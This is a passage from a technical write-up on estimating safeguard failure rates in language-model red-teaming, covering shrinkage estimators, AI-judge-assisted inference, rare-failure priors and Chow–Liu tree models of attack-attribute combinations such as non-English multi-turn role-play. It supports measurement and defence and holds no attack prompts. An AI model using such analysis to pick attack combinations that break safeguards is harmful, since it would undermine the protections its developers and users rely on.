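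Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, applied the Fay–Herriot weight to language-model benchmarks. Their subgroups were topics or tasks within a benchmark, and they replaced the linear regression with boosted decision trees, which can learn interactions that aren't specified in advance. They tested four small language models and repeated the sampling 1,000 times. On the multiple-choice datasets, the combined estimate's average squared error was 30% lower than the direct estimate's and 20% lower than that of the regression alone.

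They also gave every subgroup the same number of questions, to see how the gain changes with sample size. The table shows the median squared error across datasets, relative to the direct estimate.

| Questions per subgroup | Regression alone | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 1.52 | 0.86 |

With more data, the regression alone compares less well because the direct estimate's error shrinks while the regression's bias mostly remains. The combined estimate gives the regression less weight as the direct estimate improves. But the combined estimate is not always the best choice. On the text-generation tasks of BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, the direct estimate had a squared error of 0.0010 and the combined estimate 0.0016. On two tabular datasets with fewer than ten subgroups, the regression alone did better, perhaps because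 having so few subgroups made the estimate of σ² poor.

Fogliato and colleagues removed groups of features one at a time to see how much each group contributed to the regression's predictions. Removing the language model's identity or its confidence scores hurt the predictions most. Removing the topic descriptions made little difference, so the regression was mostly predicting that a model would do about as well on one topic as on another.

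Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, built the structure of the attributes into the prior. For a subgroup g defined by sex and age, their model of the true rate is

μ_g = θ_g + τ₀ζ₀ + τ_sex ζ_sex + τ_age ζ_age + τ_both ζ_g

Here θ_g is a default value and each ζ is a standard normal variable. All subgroups share ζ₀, subgroups of the same sex share ζ_sex, and subgroups of the same age share ζ_age. The last term is specific to one subgroup. Each τ controls how much one kind of effect can contribute, so two combinations borrow more from each other when they share more attributes.

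SureMap is named partly after Stein's unbiased risk estimate, or SURE, a formula that estimates squared error from the same data used to fit the model. The method picks the τ values that minimise this estimate, so it needs no held-out data. With k attributes there are 2^k values of τ, so three attributes have 8. Ten yes/no attributes have 1,024, as many as there are cells in the table, so a red team would have to drop most of the higher-order terms.

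In one test, Khodak and colleagues trained an income classifier on census data from California and estimated its error rates by race, sex and age in 50 other states and territories. They used results from all 50 to set the default values. With a tenth of the data, the average error of their estimates in the typical state was half that of the direct estimates, and the estimates were worse in only two of the 50. A developer could likewise set the defaults from earlier campaigns or tests of the previous model version.

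Adding a shared overall effect and then single-attribute effects reduced the error, but adding pairwise effects left it unchanged or made it slightly worse. This agrees with the other two papers and is encouraging for teams that can fit only a few coefficients. However, these studies did not involve a search for weaknesses, whereas red-teamers deliberately look for pairings that break a safeguard. Interactions may well matter more in their data than in hospital records or census tables.

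### Using a judge's scores

Many red teams have far more transcripts than people can label. An AI judge, a model that grades transcripts, can score them all cheaply but makes mistakes. Kawano, Li and Parker (September 2026) combine such scores with Fay–Herriot shrinkage in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*. They divide an evaluation into domains, such as types of task, and estimate the average result in each domain from a random sample of human labels or graded answers.

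Their first step corrects each direct estimate for the luck of the draw:

direct estimate + λ × (judge's average over all transcripts − judge's average over the labelled ones)

Suppose the developer has 200 transcripts of the triple, and people label ten of them and find two failures. The judge's average score, read as a probability of failure, is 12% over all 200 transcripts but 15% over those ten. The labelled transcripts therefore look somewhat worse than usual, and with λ = 1 the estimate falls from 20% to 17%. This version, called prediction-powered inference, removes any constant bias in the judge. If the judge scores everything 5 points too high, both averages rise by 5 points and the error cancels.

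A judge that is bad at telling failures from passes can still make the estimate worse. Kawano and colleagues therefore fit λ to the labelled data from all domains together, which gives a useless judge a λ near zero. If λ were 0.4 in the example, the estimate would be 18.8%. In one of their tests with a weak predictor, fixing λ at 1 raised the typical error from 8.2 to 10.6 percentage points, while fitting λ gave an error of 8.0.

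The second step shrinks these corrected estimates toward a regression's predictions, with the weight σ²/(σ² + d) as before. The correction usually reduces d, so the corrected estimates get more weight. The regression predicts the true rate in each domain from the judge's average score there. A judge can be much more useful for predicting these rates than for grading single transcripts. In a test on user ratings of AI responses, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.40 with individual ratings but 0.93 with domain averages, because random errors on single responses cancel out when they are averaged.

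An extension replaces the single random effect with one effect for each level of a taxonomy. In a benchmark, each type of task then has its own effect and one it shares with other tasks from the same source. If the source makes no difference, the estimated variance of the source effect shrinks toward zero. This works well for nested categories, but red-team attributes usually cross. A single hierarchy can place Korean role-play under "role-play" or under "Korean" but not both, whereas the SureMap prior can use both.

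Kawano's team tested the method on two datasets for which they knew every result. In the first, they estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on 9,324 benchmark questions in 34 types of task, using the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly in place of a judge. The second was PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people rated AI responses from 1 to 100. The team split its 68,371 ratings into 63 domains by language model and type of conversation, and used OpenAI's small gpt-5-nano as the judge. They drew 100 random samples of 10% from each dataset. The table gives the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical error, and how often the 95% intervals contained the true value.

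| Estimator | phi-4 accuracy: error in points | phi-4 accuracy: coverage | User ratings: error | User ratings: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 8.2 | 93.5% | 2.51 | 95.0% |
| Corrected, λ fitted | 7.4 | 94.2% | 2.42 | 95.0% |
| Corrected and smoothed | 6.1 | 94.4% | 2.25 | 94.5% |
| With taxonomy | 5.9 | 94.2% | 1.94 | 96.4% |

The full method cuts the typical error by 28% on the benchmark and by 22% on the ratings, and its intervals still contain the true value about as often as their stated level. The gains depended on having an informative prediction to shrink toward. Shrinking toward a common average without any predictor only reduced the benchmark error from 8.2 to 8.0 points.

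With the ratings, Kawano's team also tried adding facts about each response, such as its length and whether the user chose it over an alternative. This lowered the smoothed estimator's error to 1.53, but adding the taxonomy as well raised it to 1.72. The team concludes that the best structure differs between datasets, and the paper includes a cross-validation score for choosing one. Adding such facts probably won't help as much in red-teaming. Users rated the responses they chose 82 on average and the others 54, so the choice was already a rough rating, and red teams rarely have an equivalent for every transcript.

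A red team could more easily copy the predictor used in the benchmark test. If it replays a stored set of attacks on each new model, it knows how often each attack worked on earlier models. New attacks have no such record, so the team has to use a judge instead.

### When failures are rare

These four papers estimate accuracy, error rates and satisfaction. These quantities are mostly far from zero, and the evaluators can measure them with dozens of observations. The normal approximation behind the Fay–Herriot formula works poorly for rare red-team failures. If the regression predicts a failure rate of 2% and σ is 5 points, the model assigns a 34% probability to a negative failure rate.

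The usual estimate of the sampling variance d, z(1 − z)/n, causes a worse problem because it equals zero when no attempt fails. The weighted estimate then depends entirely on the observed rate, so it is 0% even after only ten attempts. Kawano and colleagues left out any domain whose sampled labels all agreed, an average of 0.6 of the 34 domains in each benchmark sample. Such domains would be common in red-team data. At a true failure rate of 2%, a domain with 27 attempts has a 58% chance of showing no failures.

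One remedy is to pool the variance. Herlihy and colleagues estimate a single variance per observation from all subgroups and divide it by each subgroup's size, so no subgroup gets a variance of zero. In their data, intervals based on separate variances missed the true value too often, and pooling fixed this. But a shared variance fits badly when some combinations fail 1% of the time and others 40%, because a yes/no outcome varies much more at 40%.

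A binomial likelihood is a better remedy. It models the number of failures in n attempts directly. The logistic multilevel model does this, and so does the beta prior from the previous section if its mean comes from the regression. A beta prior with a mean of 8% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points carries as much weight as about 28 attempts. The table compares this prior with the Fay–Herriot formula for ten attempts.

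| Failures in 10 attempts | Direct estimate | Fay–Herriot | Beta prior with binomial likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 5.9% |
| 1 | 10% | 8.4% | 8.5% |
| 2 | 20% | 9.6% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 40% | 11.0% | 16.3% |

The Fay–Herriot estimate jumps from 0% to 8.4% with the first failure and then hardly moves, because each further failure also raises the estimated variance and so lowers the weight on the data. The method therefore gives more weight to low failure counts, which may be luck, than to high ones, the opposite of what a safety test needs. The beta estimate rises by 2.6 percentage points with each failure.

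Some statisticians smooth on the log-odds scale instead, as Gao and Wakefield did in 2024 for survey proportions. This keeps estimates between 0 and 100%, but it doesn't by itself solve the problem of empty cells, because the log-odds of a raw rate of zero are undefined.

A binomial likelihood also doesn't prevent the estimate for a dangerous combination from being pulled toward a low average. Suppose the triple really fails 40% of the time. After 4 failures in 10 attempts, the Fay–Herriot estimate is 11%. After 40 failures in 100 attempts, it is still only 24%, and the beta estimate is 33%. Setting σ to 5 points assumes that rates as high as 40% almost never occur when the regression predicts 8%, and overcoming that assumption takes a lot of data. A prior with heavier tails would require less.

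Khodak and colleagues warn that their method is biased toward showing less disparity between groups, and they advise users to look at the intervals as well as the estimates. But the intervals from Fogliato and colleagues guarantee 95% coverage only on average across subgroups, so they could miss the few most dangerous combinations and still meet the guarantee. Fogliato and colleagues also point out that someone who cares about only some of the subgroups should not minimise the average error over all of them. Red teams are usually in that position, so they have good reason to publish the direct estimate and the raw counts next to any smoothed figure.

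Interaction terms help if similar combinations also fail unusually often. For example, if non-English role-play has a high failure rate in single-turn attempts too, the interaction term raises the prediction for the triple from 8% to 14.8%. With 4 failures in 10 attempts at the triple, the Fay–Herriot estimate is then 17% instead of 11%. If only the triple is dangerous, data on single attributes and pairs won't show it, and the developer has to make more attempts at the triple itself.

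## How does a tree model estimate combinations from pairs?

The original pool contains only failures, so the developer cannot fit a regression to it. However, the developer has three pair tables, each with the joint distribution of two attributes. A tree model uses such tables to estimate how often every combination occurs. It links the attributes without forming a loop, and it assumes that attributes without a direct link are related only through the attributes between them.

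The estimates depend on which links the model uses. Ten attributes make 45 pairs, but a tree that connects them has only nine links, and there are 100 million possible trees. *Approximating Discrete Probability Distributions with Dependence Trees* (Chow and Liu, 1968) gives a method for finding the best tree without trying them all.

### Building the tree

The method has four steps:

1. Make a pair table for every two attributes.
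2. Calculate the mutual information of each pair.
3. Go through the pairs from the highest mutual information to the lowest. Link each pair unless the link would close a loop, and stop when the links connect all the attributes.
4. Multiply the linked pair tables together to get a share for each combination.

Mutual information measures how far two attributes are from independent. For attributes X and Y it is

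I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) × ln[P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

The sum runs over the cells of the pair table. The ratio inside the logarithm is Good's association factor, which is 1 when the attributes are independent, so every term is then zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The calculation for role-play and multi-turn looks like this:

| Cell | Share among failures | Share under independence | Contribution in nats |
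|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 20% | 12% | 0.102 |
| Role-play only | 20% | 28% | −0.067 |
| Multi-turn only | 10% | 18% | −0.059 |
| Neither | 50% | 42% | 0.087 |

The contributions add up to 0.063 nats. The same calculation gives 0.046 for non-English and role-play and 0.006 for non-English and multi-turn. The tree therefore links role-play to each of the other two attributes. A third link would close a loop, so the method leaves it out.

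The product formula multiplies the single-attribute shares and then corrects them with one association factor per link:

P_T(x) = Π P(x_i) × Π P(x_i, x_j) / (P(x_i) P(x_j))

The first product runs over attributes and the second over links. For all three attributes together, this gives 0.024 × 1.67 × 1.75 = 0.07. Cancelling terms leaves a simpler version:

0.14 × 0.20 / 0.40 = 7%

Role-play accounts for 40% of failures. Of those, half are multi-turn and 35% are non-English. The tree model assumes these two attributes are unrelated among role-play failures, so it estimates that 0.40 × 0.50 × 0.35 = 7% of failures have all three attributes, compared with 2.4% if all three were independent. This formula also works when campaigns disagree slightly about how common role-play is. It uses one overall share for role-play and takes only conditional shares from each campaign, so the estimates still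 add up to 100%.

If a combination leaves an attribute unspecified, its share is the sum over the missing attribute's values. Failures that are non-English and multi-turn make up 7% with role-play and 0.60 × 1/6 × 1/10 = 1% without it. The total of 8% matches the developer's third pair table, which the estimate did not use. This match supports the tree, although any triple share from 2% to 8% would also fit all three pair tables.

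The other two possible trees fit worse:

| Attribute in the middle | Total mutual information of the links | Estimate for the triple | Unlinked pair: tree's estimate and recorded share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 0.110 | 7.0% | 8.0%, recorded 8% |
| Multi-turn | 0.069 | 5.3% | 8.8%, recorded 14% |
| Non-English | 0.052 | 5.6% | 12.8%, recorded 20% |

Taking the strongest pairs first always produces the tree with the highest total. Suppose a tree lacks the strongest pair. Adding that link closes a loop, and removing another link from the loop leaves a tree whose total is at least as high. The same argument applies to each later link. Chow and Liu took the procedure from Joseph Kruskal, who had used it to find trees of minimum total length. The resulting tree is called a maximum-weight spanning tree, with mutual information as the weight.

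For ten yes/no attributes, a tree has 19 free parameters, while a full table of combinations has 1,023. The first attribute in the tree needs one parameter, the share of cases where it is present. Each of the other nine needs two, its share when its neighbour in the tree is present and its share when that neighbour is absent.

The relationship between two attributes weakens as the path between them in the tree gets longer. For yes/no attributes, their correlation is the product of the correlations along that path. The two links in the example have correlations of 0.36 and 0.31, so the tree implies a correlation of 0.11 between non-English and multi-turn. Two attributes separated by four links of 0.35 each would have a correlation of only 0.015.

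### Why this tree is the closest

Chow and Liu judged a model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. For a true distribution P and a model Q, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln[P(x) / Q(x)]

This is the average log ratio between the true probability of a combination and the model's probability, with each combination weighted by its true probability. It is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It is infinite if the model gives probability zero to a combination that can occur.

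To find the divergence of a tree, take the logarithm of the product formula:

ln P_T(x) = Σ ln P(x_i) + Σ ln[P(x_i, x_j) / (P(x_i) P(x_j))]

Now average both sides over P. The average of ln P(x_i) is −H(X_i), where H is the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an attribute is. The average of each link's term is its mutual information, by definition. The average of ln P(x) is −H(X), the negative entropy of the whole table. Subtracting gives

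D(P‖P_T) = [Σ H(X_i) − H(X)] − Σ I(X_i; X_j)

The bracket is the same for every tree, so the tree with the most mutual information has the smallest divergence. The bracket is also the divergence of the independence estimate, which has no links. Each link therefore reduces the divergence by its mutual information.

This derivation uses the true pair tables for the links. Changing them can only make the fit worse, because it adds a divergence for each attribute given its neighbour, and a divergence is never negative. The same reasoning applies when a team has only a sample. Minimising the divergence from the recorded shares then means choosing the tree under which the recorded data are most probable.

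The developer can't calculate the bracketed term, because H(X) requires the full table, but can rank the trees using only the pair tables. The best tree is 0.041 nats closer to the truth than the runner-up, whatever the triple share is. In an example by Chow and Liu with four yes/no variables and a known distribution, the best trees had a divergence of 0.094 nats, compared with 0.364 for independence. Three trees tied for best because three candidates for the last link had the same mutual information.

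A small divergence doesn't guarantee a good estimate for a rare combination. For a divergence of D nats, Pinsker's inequality limits the error in any combination's share to √(D/2). At 0.01 nats, the limit is 7 percentage points, as large as the developer's entire estimate for the triple. A limit of 1 point requires a divergence of 0.0002 nats.

### Two trees give a failure rate

If a team also has the attributes of attempts that did not fail, it can fit one tree to the failures and another to the non-failures, each with its own links, and apply Bayes' rule:

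P(F | a) = P(a | F) P(F) / [P(a | F) P(F) + P(a | not F) P(not F)]

Suppose that 5% of attempts fail in some campaign, and that the triple makes up 7% of failures according to the first tree and 1% of non-failures according to the second. The failure rate of the triple is then

0.07 × 0.05 / (0.07 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.95) = 27%

If the team instead used the independence estimate of 2.4% for the failures, the rate would be 11%. The numerator is the joint failure probability, which is 0.35% under the tree model and 0.12% if the attributes are assumed independent.

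The failure rate depends just as much on the share among non-failures. With the 7% unchanged, a share of 0.5% among non-failures gives a failure rate of 42%, and a share of 2% gives 16%. Non-failures are usually plentiful, so the team can often check this share by counting. The share among failures is less certain because a campaign of 1,000 attempts would have only 50 failures. The 7% would then have a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, even if the tree were correct. Lowering or raising it by one standard error changes the failure rate to 18% or 34%.

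A single tree with failure as an extra attribute would be simpler, but it couldn't represent the same patterns. If failure were linked to both role-play and multi-turn, those two couldn't also be linked to each other, because that would close a loop. The model would then have to treat them as unrelated once the outcome is known.

In the two-tree model, the log-odds of failure have the same form as in a logistic regression with pairwise interactions, because the log of the ratio between the two shares is a sum of terms for single attributes and linked pairs. With ten attributes, each tree links nine pairs, so the model has at most 18 of the 45 possible interactions, and the pair tables determine which ones.

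Chow and Liu tested tree models on about 19,000 digits handwritten by four inventory clerks in a department store. A scanner recorded 96 yes/no measurements of each sample. They used 6,947 of the samples to fit ten trees, one for each digit from 0 to 9, and then used the trees to classify the other 12,000.

| Model for each digit | Misclassified |
|---|---|
| Independent measurements | 0.901% |
| Each measurement linked to the previous one | 0.829% |
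| Best tree | 0.417% |

Almost all of the improvement came from choosing the right links, since an arbitrary tree did little better than assuming independence. The result is encouraging for small samples, because there were only about 700 training examples per digit for 96 measurements. But classifying digits is easier than estimating probabilities accurately, which is what a red team needs. The correct digit's tree only has to give the example a higher probability than the other nine trees do, and it can do that even when the probabilities are far off.

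### Separating the attack from the response

Red-teamers choose some attributes, such as language and framing. Other attributes, such as the type of harm and whether the answer contained working instructions or a warning, describe the model's response. Several links in an ordinary tree may reflect the red team's habits, such as writing role-plays that run over many turns.

A conditional Chow–Liu tree models only one set of attributes given the other. Kirshner, Smyth and Robertson developed it in *Conditional Chow-Liu Tree Structures for Modeling Discrete-Valued Vector Time Series* (2004) to simulate daily rainfall at networks of weather stations in Australia and the United States, given the previous day's rainfall. A red team could use it to model responses given attacks.

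For each response attribute, the algorithm first finds the attack attribute that has the most mutual information with it. It then merges all the attack attributes into a single point, links that point to each response attribute with that mutual information as the weight, and builds a maximum-weight tree. Finally, it splits the point back into the original attack attributes. Because they were merged, no path connects one attack attribute to another, and the model requires no assumption about how the red team combined them. The result can be several separate trees. Among all models of this form, the resulting model has the smallest divergence from the true distribution of responses, averaged over the attacks.

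In the method of Kirshner and colleagues, each separate tree contains at most one attack attribute. If the only response attribute is whether the model failed, failure can be linked to only one attack attribute, perhaps role-play, and the method then predicts the same failure rate for role-play in English and in Korean. The method is therefore better suited to studying how several features of a response go together than to finding dangerous combinations of attack attributes. Two separate trees are better for finding those combinations.

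### How many failures does a tree need?

If the links are correct, a tree can be far more precise than counting, but mainly for combinations of many attributes. For three attributes, the improvement is modest. With 100 failures coded on all three and a true share of 7%, counting the triple directly gives a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the tree estimate.

The gain grows as a combination becomes rarer. Suppose that 40% of failures involve role-play, and that five other attributes each occur in 30% of role-play failures, independently of each other. All six attributes then occur together in about one failure in 1,000. With 1,000 failures, the standard error of a direct estimate is as large as the estimate itself. The tree's standard error is only 18% of the estimate, because it multiplies six shares, each estimated from hundreds of failures.

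These figures take the links as given, and finding the links can require much more data. Bhattacharyya, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Near-Optimal Learning of Tree-Structured Distributions by Chow-Liu*, asked how many samples the method needs to find a tree whose divergence is within ε nats of the best possible. For k attributes with a fixed number of values, and apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the answer is

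k / ε if the true distribution is a tree

k² / ε² if it may not be

For ten attributes and a tolerance of 0.1 nats, the two expressions equal 100 and 10,000. The expressions omit constants, so these numbers can't be used as sample sizes, but they show how differently the two cases scale. Halving the tolerance doubles the required sample size in the first case and quadruples it in the second.

For example, suppose three yes/no attributes, X, Y and Z, are each present half the time, and each pair agrees about 75% of the time. The best tree may or may not link Y and Z, depending on whether they agree slightly more or slightly less than 75% of the time. Estimating how often Y and Z agree with a standard error of 1 percentage point takes about 1,900 samples, and reducing the error to half a point takes four times as many.

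If the truth is a tree in which Y lies between X and Z, the comparison is easier. The pair X and Z can rival the pair Y and Z only if X and Y almost always agree. The two estimates of mutual information then rise and fall together, and most of the sampling error cancels when the method compares them. The proof makes this precise with an identity:

I(Y; Z) − I(X; Z) = I(Y; Z | X) − I(X; Z | Y)

The vertical bar means the mutual information is measured separately for each value of the third attribute and then averaged. In a true tree, the last term is zero. The method only has to distinguish zero from a positive number, which takes fewer samples than measuring either quantity accurately.

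Red-team attributes are unlikely to form an exact tree, so the larger bound is the safer guide, although it describes the worst case. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also show that filling in the tables for a fixed set of links takes a number of samples proportional to k/ε, even if the true distribution is not a tree. A team that has good reason to reuse the links from an earlier campaign can therefore collect much less data. Attributes with many values require more samples, and when the true distribution is a tree, the upper bound grows with the cube of the number of values.

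Tan, Anandkumar and colleagues (2009), in *A Large-Deviation Analysis of the Maximum-Likelihood Learning of Markov Tree Structures*, studied the chance of getting any link wrong. If the truth is a tree that connects all the attributes, this chance falls exponentially with the number of samples n, roughly as e^(−nK). The most likely mistake changes only one link: a pair that is not directly linked in the true tree replaces a link on the path between its two attributes. When the two pairs are hard to tell apart, the rate for such a swap is approximately

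K ≈ (I₁ − I₂)² / (2V)

Here I₁ and I₂ are the mutual information of the true link and its rival, and V is the variance across failures of the difference between the log ratios in the two sums. A link is easy to find if it is much stronger than its rival and V is not too large.

Suppose the developer's failures follow the tree with role-play in the middle. The most likely mistake is to link non-English to multi-turn instead of to role-play. These two links differ in mutual information by 0.041, and V is 0.080, so K is about 0.010. In the long run, each additional 100 failures cuts the chance of this mistake by a factor of about 2.8. A normal approximation puts the chance at about 7% with 100 fully coded failures and below 0.1% with 500. The mistake would lower the estimate for the triple from 7% to 5.3%.

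If the pair tables come from separate campaigns, their errors no longer cancel. With 100 failures in each campaign, the chance of the swap rises from 7% to about 10%.

A team can put its own estimates into the formula for K, but the result may be unreliable when links are weak. In one simulation by Tan and colleagues, a central attribute changed the probability of each of its neighbours only from 49% to 51%. They needed about eight million samples before the rate they calculated from the data was close to the true one.

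The exponential guarantee also fails if an attribute is unrelated to all the others. No link to that attribute is then informative, so the method picks one based on chance patterns in the data. Even when the true distribution is not a tree, the chance of missing the best tree falls exponentially if any of several equally good trees counts as correct. If two trees are nearly tied, a team can also average over them instead of choosing one.

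### When unrelated attributes look related

The standard method always connects all the attributes, even if some are independent. Estimated mutual information can't be negative, so chance patterns in a sample push it above zero for almost every unrelated pair.

The size of this bias follows from an older result by Miller, which Jiao, Venkat and colleagues (2014), in *Minimax Estimation of Functionals of Discrete Distributions*, restate. If a variable has S possible values and a team calculates its entropy from the raw shares of n samples, the result is too low by about (S − 1)/(2n) on average. Mutual information equals H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y). A yes/no attribute has two values and a pair table has four cells, so the bias for a pair is

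−1/(2n) − 1/(2n) + 3/(2n) = 1/(2n)

At n = 100, this is 0.005 nats, so two independent attributes would show about as much mutual information as the developer's weakest pair, which has 0.006 nats.

The bias barely affects the ranking if all attributes are yes/no and all pair tables have the same number of failures, because it raises every pair by the same amount. Red-team data may not meet either condition. A pair table from a campaign with 50 failures has a bias of 0.010 nats, compared with 0.0005 for one with 1,000, so small campaigns tend to produce links that look too strong. For attributes with r and c values, the bias is (r − 1)(c − 1)/(2n). The 9 risk categories and 12 attack strategies in AutoRedClaw would appear to have a link of about 0.088 nats after 500 successful attacks even if they were independent, which is more than the strongest real link in the running example.

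Random variation can also make unrelated attributes look linked. With 100 failures, the estimated mutual information between two independent yes/no attributes exceeds 0.019 nats in 5% of samples. With ten unrelated attributes, the method searches 45 pairs, and the strongest would typically reach about 0.03 nats. A team with 100 failures should therefore be sceptical of links at that level and can leave them out. This produces a forest, a set of separate trees that the model treats as independent.

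The Miller–Madow correction, the simplest one for this bias, subtracts (r − 1)(c − 1)/(2n) from each estimate. It works well if the number of samples, n, is much larger than the number of cells, and in the worst case it needs n to be that large.

Jiao and colleagues developed an estimator that needs fewer samples than the raw method. Rare cells make entropy hard to estimate because the function −p ln p in the entropy formula curves sharply there. For those cells, the estimator replaces the function with a close polynomial approximation, because counts give unbiased estimates of the powers of p. For common cells, it uses the raw share with a small correction. In the worst case, it performs about as well with n samples as the raw method does with n ln n. The number of samples it needs grows with S/ln S instead of S.

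They report substantial improvements over the standard Chow–Liu algorithm when they use the estimator to choose links. A pair of yes/no attributes has only four cells, so for such pairs most red teams would gain little from anything beyond the simple correction. The better estimator could matter for a table of 108 pairings, many with only a few failures.

### Smoothing the pair tables

A tree can give a positive estimate for a combination that never appears in the data. None of the 20 failures in the section on smoothing had all three attributes. Eight involved role-play, and of those eight, four were multi-turn and three were non-English. Without any smoothing, the tree estimates the triple's share as 8/20 × 4/8 × 3/8 = 7.5%. The smoothed estimates for the same failures ranged from 0.5% to 3.5%. If the true share were 7.5%, a sample of 20 would contain no triples 21% of the time, so the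 data are consistent with the tree's estimate.

But if a linked pair never appears in the data, every combination that contains it gets a share of zero. If one of those combinations occurs later, the divergence is infinite. Bhattacharyya and colleagues avoid this by adding one to each count within a conditional table, which for a yes/no attribute is Laplace's rule. Their k/ε result for filling in the tables applies to this method. If none of the eight role-play failures had been non-English, the rule would give non-English a share of 1/10 among them instead of zero.

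The rule pulls every share toward 50%, which is too high for rare attributes. If an attribute occurs in 2% of all failures and in none of the eight with role-play, adding one gives it an estimated share of 10% among role-play failures, five times its overall share. The overall share is a better baseline. With a weight of two failures, it gives an estimate of 0.4%.

A team can also smooth each pair table as a whole toward independence, which weakens the estimated link between the two attributes. If each of the developer's pair tables comes from 100 failures and the independence baseline counts as 20 imaginary ones, the baseline gets a weight of 20/120. The share for role-play and multi-turn falls from 20% to 18.7%, and the share for non-English and role-play falls from 14% to 13%. The estimate for the triple becomes 0.187 × 0.13 / 0.40, or 6.1%.

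The same 20 imaginary failures get a weight of 29% in a pair table built from 50 real failures and 2% in one built from 1,000. If the team smooths the tables before choosing the links, the estimated mutual information therefore falls most in small campaigns, where its upward bias is largest.

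## Which dependencies can a tree not represent?

More data and better smoothing improve a tree's pair tables, but they can't add a dependence that the links leave out. *Tree-dependent Component Analysis* (2013) splits the divergence of a fitted tree Q from the true distribution P into two parts:

D(P‖Q) = D(P‖P_T) + D(P_T‖Q)

Here P_T is a tree with the same links as Q but with the true pair tables. The second part comes from errors in the estimated tables and shrinks as the team collects data. The first part stays the same however much data the team has. As the previous section showed, it equals

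D(P‖P_T) = total dependence − Σ I(X_i; X_j)

Total dependence is the divergence of the independence estimate from the true distribution, Σ H(X_i) − H(X). A tree loses whatever part of this total its linked pairs do not account for. The loss is zero when the true distribution is a tree, and it can be as large as the total dependence.

### Three-way interactions

The developer's three pair tables allow the share of failures with all three attributes, t, to be anywhere from 2% to 8%. Once t is fixed, the other seven cells follow by subtraction. For example, 20% of failures are both role-play and multi-turn, so 20% − t have those two attributes without being non-English. Failures that are only non-English make up 20% − 14% − 8% + t = t − 2%, where adding t corrects for subtracting the failures with all three attributes twice.

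| Attributes present | Share among failures | t = 2% | t = 7% | t = 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | t | 2% | 7% | 8% |
| Role-play and multi-turn only | 20% − t | 18% | 13% | 12% |
| Non-English and role-play only | 14% − t | 12% | 7% | 6% |
| Non-English and multi-turn only | 8% − t | 6% | 1% | 0% |
| Role-play only | 6% + t | 8% | 13% | 14% |
| Multi-turn only | 2% + t | 4% | 9% | 10% |
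| Non-English only | t − 2% | 0% | 5% | 6% |
| None | 52% − t | 50% | 45% | 44% |

No share can be negative, so t must be at least 2% (from the non-English-only cell) and at most 8% (from the cell for non-English and multi-turn). The remaining cells set weaker limits. *Generalized Fréchet Bounds for Cell Entries in Multidimensional Contingency Tables* (Uhler and Richards, 2017) gives a general formula for these bounds.

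Their formula does not use the last row of the table, which here only limits t to at most 52%. That row can matter when pair tables come from different campaigns. *Tree Bounds for Sums of Bernoulli Random Variables* (Padmanabhan and Natarajan, 2019) gives an example in which three attributes each occur in half of all cases, but no two occur together. Each pair table is possible on its own, but all three can't be right, because the attributes would need 150% of the cases. A tree fitted to two of the tables would still return estimates, with no sign of the conflict. The developer can catch such conflicts by checking that some value of t makes every cell non-negative.

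The tree's 7% estimate for all three attributes occurring together already fits the table for the unlinked pair, so adding the missing link would change nothing. An estimate of 5% would fit all three pair tables equally well. The two estimates differ only in the three-way interaction, which no pair table records.

An odds ratio shows the difference. It is the odds that a role-play failure is multi-turn, divided by the same odds for failures without role-play. If t is 7%, the ratio is 5 both in English and in other languages, so language doesn't change the association between role-play and multiple turns. If t is 5%, the ratio is 9.2 in English and 0.56 in other languages. Role-play failures would then be much more likely than other failures to be multi-turn in English, but less likely in other languages.

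Under the loss formula, the tree loses nothing if the true triple share is 7%, 0.014 nats if it is 8%, and 0.187 nats if it is 2%. The loss at 2% is more than the 0.110 nats the tree's two links capture.

### Loops

In a tree, the correlation of every unlinked pair is the product of the correlations along the path between them. This usually gives the wrong share, although the path through role-play happened to give the right one for the developer's unlinked pair.

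Suppose three attributes each occur in half of the failures and every pair has a correlation of 0.5. Bhattacharyya and colleagues showed that choosing between links can take a lot of data in this case, but the choice hardly matters here because the three pairs are equally strong and every tree has to drop one. The tree gives the dropped pair a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the product of the correlations on the two links that connect it. For two evenly split attributes with correlation ρ, the share of failures with both is (1 + ρ)/4, so the tree estimates 31% for the dropped pair instead of 37.5%. If there is no three-way interaction, it also estimates that 28% of failures have all three attributes, when the true share is 31%.

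The error grows with the length of the loop. If ten attributes form a ring in which neighbours have a correlation of 0.5, a tree has to leave out one of the links. The two attributes which that link joined are then nine links apart, so their correlation under the tree is 0.5⁹, or about 0.002, which makes two clearly related attributes look practically independent.

A loop can also make a tree overestimate. Suppose every failure is in exactly one of Korean, Spanish and Arabic, with a third in each, and a team records each language as a separate yes/no attribute. If the tree links Korean to Arabic and Arabic to Spanish, it never combines Arabic with another language. But among the two thirds of failures that are not in Arabic, half are in Korean and half in Spanish. The tree treats Korean and Spanish as independent within that group, so it estimates that 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 ≈ 17% of all failures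 are in both languages, when the true share is zero. The team can easily fix this by recording language as one attribute with three values.

### A hidden common cause

Attributes can occur together because of something the team did not record, such as who wrote each attempt. Suppose half of all failures come from expert attackers, who use each of ten techniques with probability 0.9, and half come from novices, who use each with probability 0.1. Within each group, the techniques are independent.

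All ten techniques occur together in

0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.1¹⁰ = 17.4%

of failures. Each technique occurs in half of the failures, so the independence estimate is 0.5¹⁰, or 0.1%. Each pair occurs in 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 41% of failures. Given that one technique is present, any other is therefore present with probability 0.41/0.5 = 0.82. A tree starts with one technique and multiplies by 0.82 for each of its nine links:

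0.5 × 0.82⁹ = 8.4%

Every pair has the same table, so every possible tree gives this answer. It is far better than the estimate that assumes independence, but still less than half of the true share.

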